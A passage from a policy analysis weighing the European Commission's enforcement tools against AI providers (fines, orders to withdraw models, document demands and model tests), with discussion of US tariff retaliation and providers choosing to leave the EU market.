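Mistaken orders are also harder to undo than mistaken fines. A court can cancel a fine and have the money repaid, but it can't bring back customers who have moved to a competitor. Dina reports that many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contracts and could stop spending, and that two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Wrongly taking a model off the market for a few weeks could therefore do lasting damage, even if the company later won in court.

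Waiting for proof can do more harm than acting too early. If criminals use a model to shut down a power grid while the regulator waits, a fine will not restore the electricity. This is the best reason to allow urgent orders on incomplete evidence, as long as officials have to review them quickly and lift them if the evidence turns out to be weak.

### Retaliation

Most leading providers are American, and the US government may treat an order against one of them as an attack on American business. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under its competition rules for digital platforms, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

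That threat followed a fine, so the risk of retaliation is not a general reason to prefer fines to orders. Taking a leading American model off the European market might well provoke a stronger reaction, because it would be more visible and affect more companies. A demand for documents is less likely to start a trade dispute, and unfavourable test results could help the Commission show that it was acting on safety grounds.

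Politics in Washington may also change. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and that the EU hopes this will make a global agreement on AI easier. But Trump is still president, and he threatened tariffs, which presidents have wide powers to impose. If the Commission expects tariffs, it may choose a weaker measure than the evidence supports, and providers can take this into account when they judge how believable the Commission's threats are.

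### Leaving the market by choice

A provider can also leave the EU before a regulator orders it to. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

A threat to leave the EU market is more believable from a company that earns little there. The maximum fine is based on worldwide turnover, so it equals 60 per cent of a year's EU sales for a provider that earns 5 per cent of its revenue in the EU, and 15 per cent for one that earns 20 per cent. A provider with few European customers therefore has more to fear from a fine than from a withdrawal, and may decide that the market is not worth the risk. The power to close a market has little effect on a company that is ready to leave it, as the Garante found with DeepSeek.

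A provider that left the European market would still be responsible for what it did while it was there, although a fine might be hard to collect if the company had no assets in Europe. Its model could still harm Europeans, because someone in another country could use it to attack European computers. The Commission would also have lost its easiest way to find out what the model could do.

### Documents, tests and orders

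The premise about information is clearly sound for document demands. But if a provider's records would justify taking its best model off the market, it may prefer to pay the penalty for refusing, 3 per cent of turnover, and keep them secret. The premises about weak fines therefore weaken the case for document demands as well, and the Commission needs a credible next step when a company refuses to answer.

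Tests depend less on the provider's honesty, since officials can see for themselves what the model does. They also help officials judge whether a danger is large enough to justify an order, which makes expensive mistakes less likely. However, the provider still has to supply access, and the EU can enforce that duty only with a fine. A test also changes nothing if the regulator can't act on the result, as Britain's AI Security Institute found with GPT-6 Astra.

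Of these powers, an order to restrict or withdraw a model is the most likely to matter more than a fine, but only if the harm is still going on, the provider controls the model, and the provider has a reason to obey. These conditions held for ChatGPT in Italy and for Anthropic's models in June. They do not hold for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and they may not hold for a provider that would rather pay the Commission's fine than lose its European customers.

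Fines remain the better tool for breaches that are already over. If a provider reports a serious incident two months late, an order can't undo the delay, and withdrawing the model would punish its users for it. A fine at least gives the provider a reason to report the next incident sooner.
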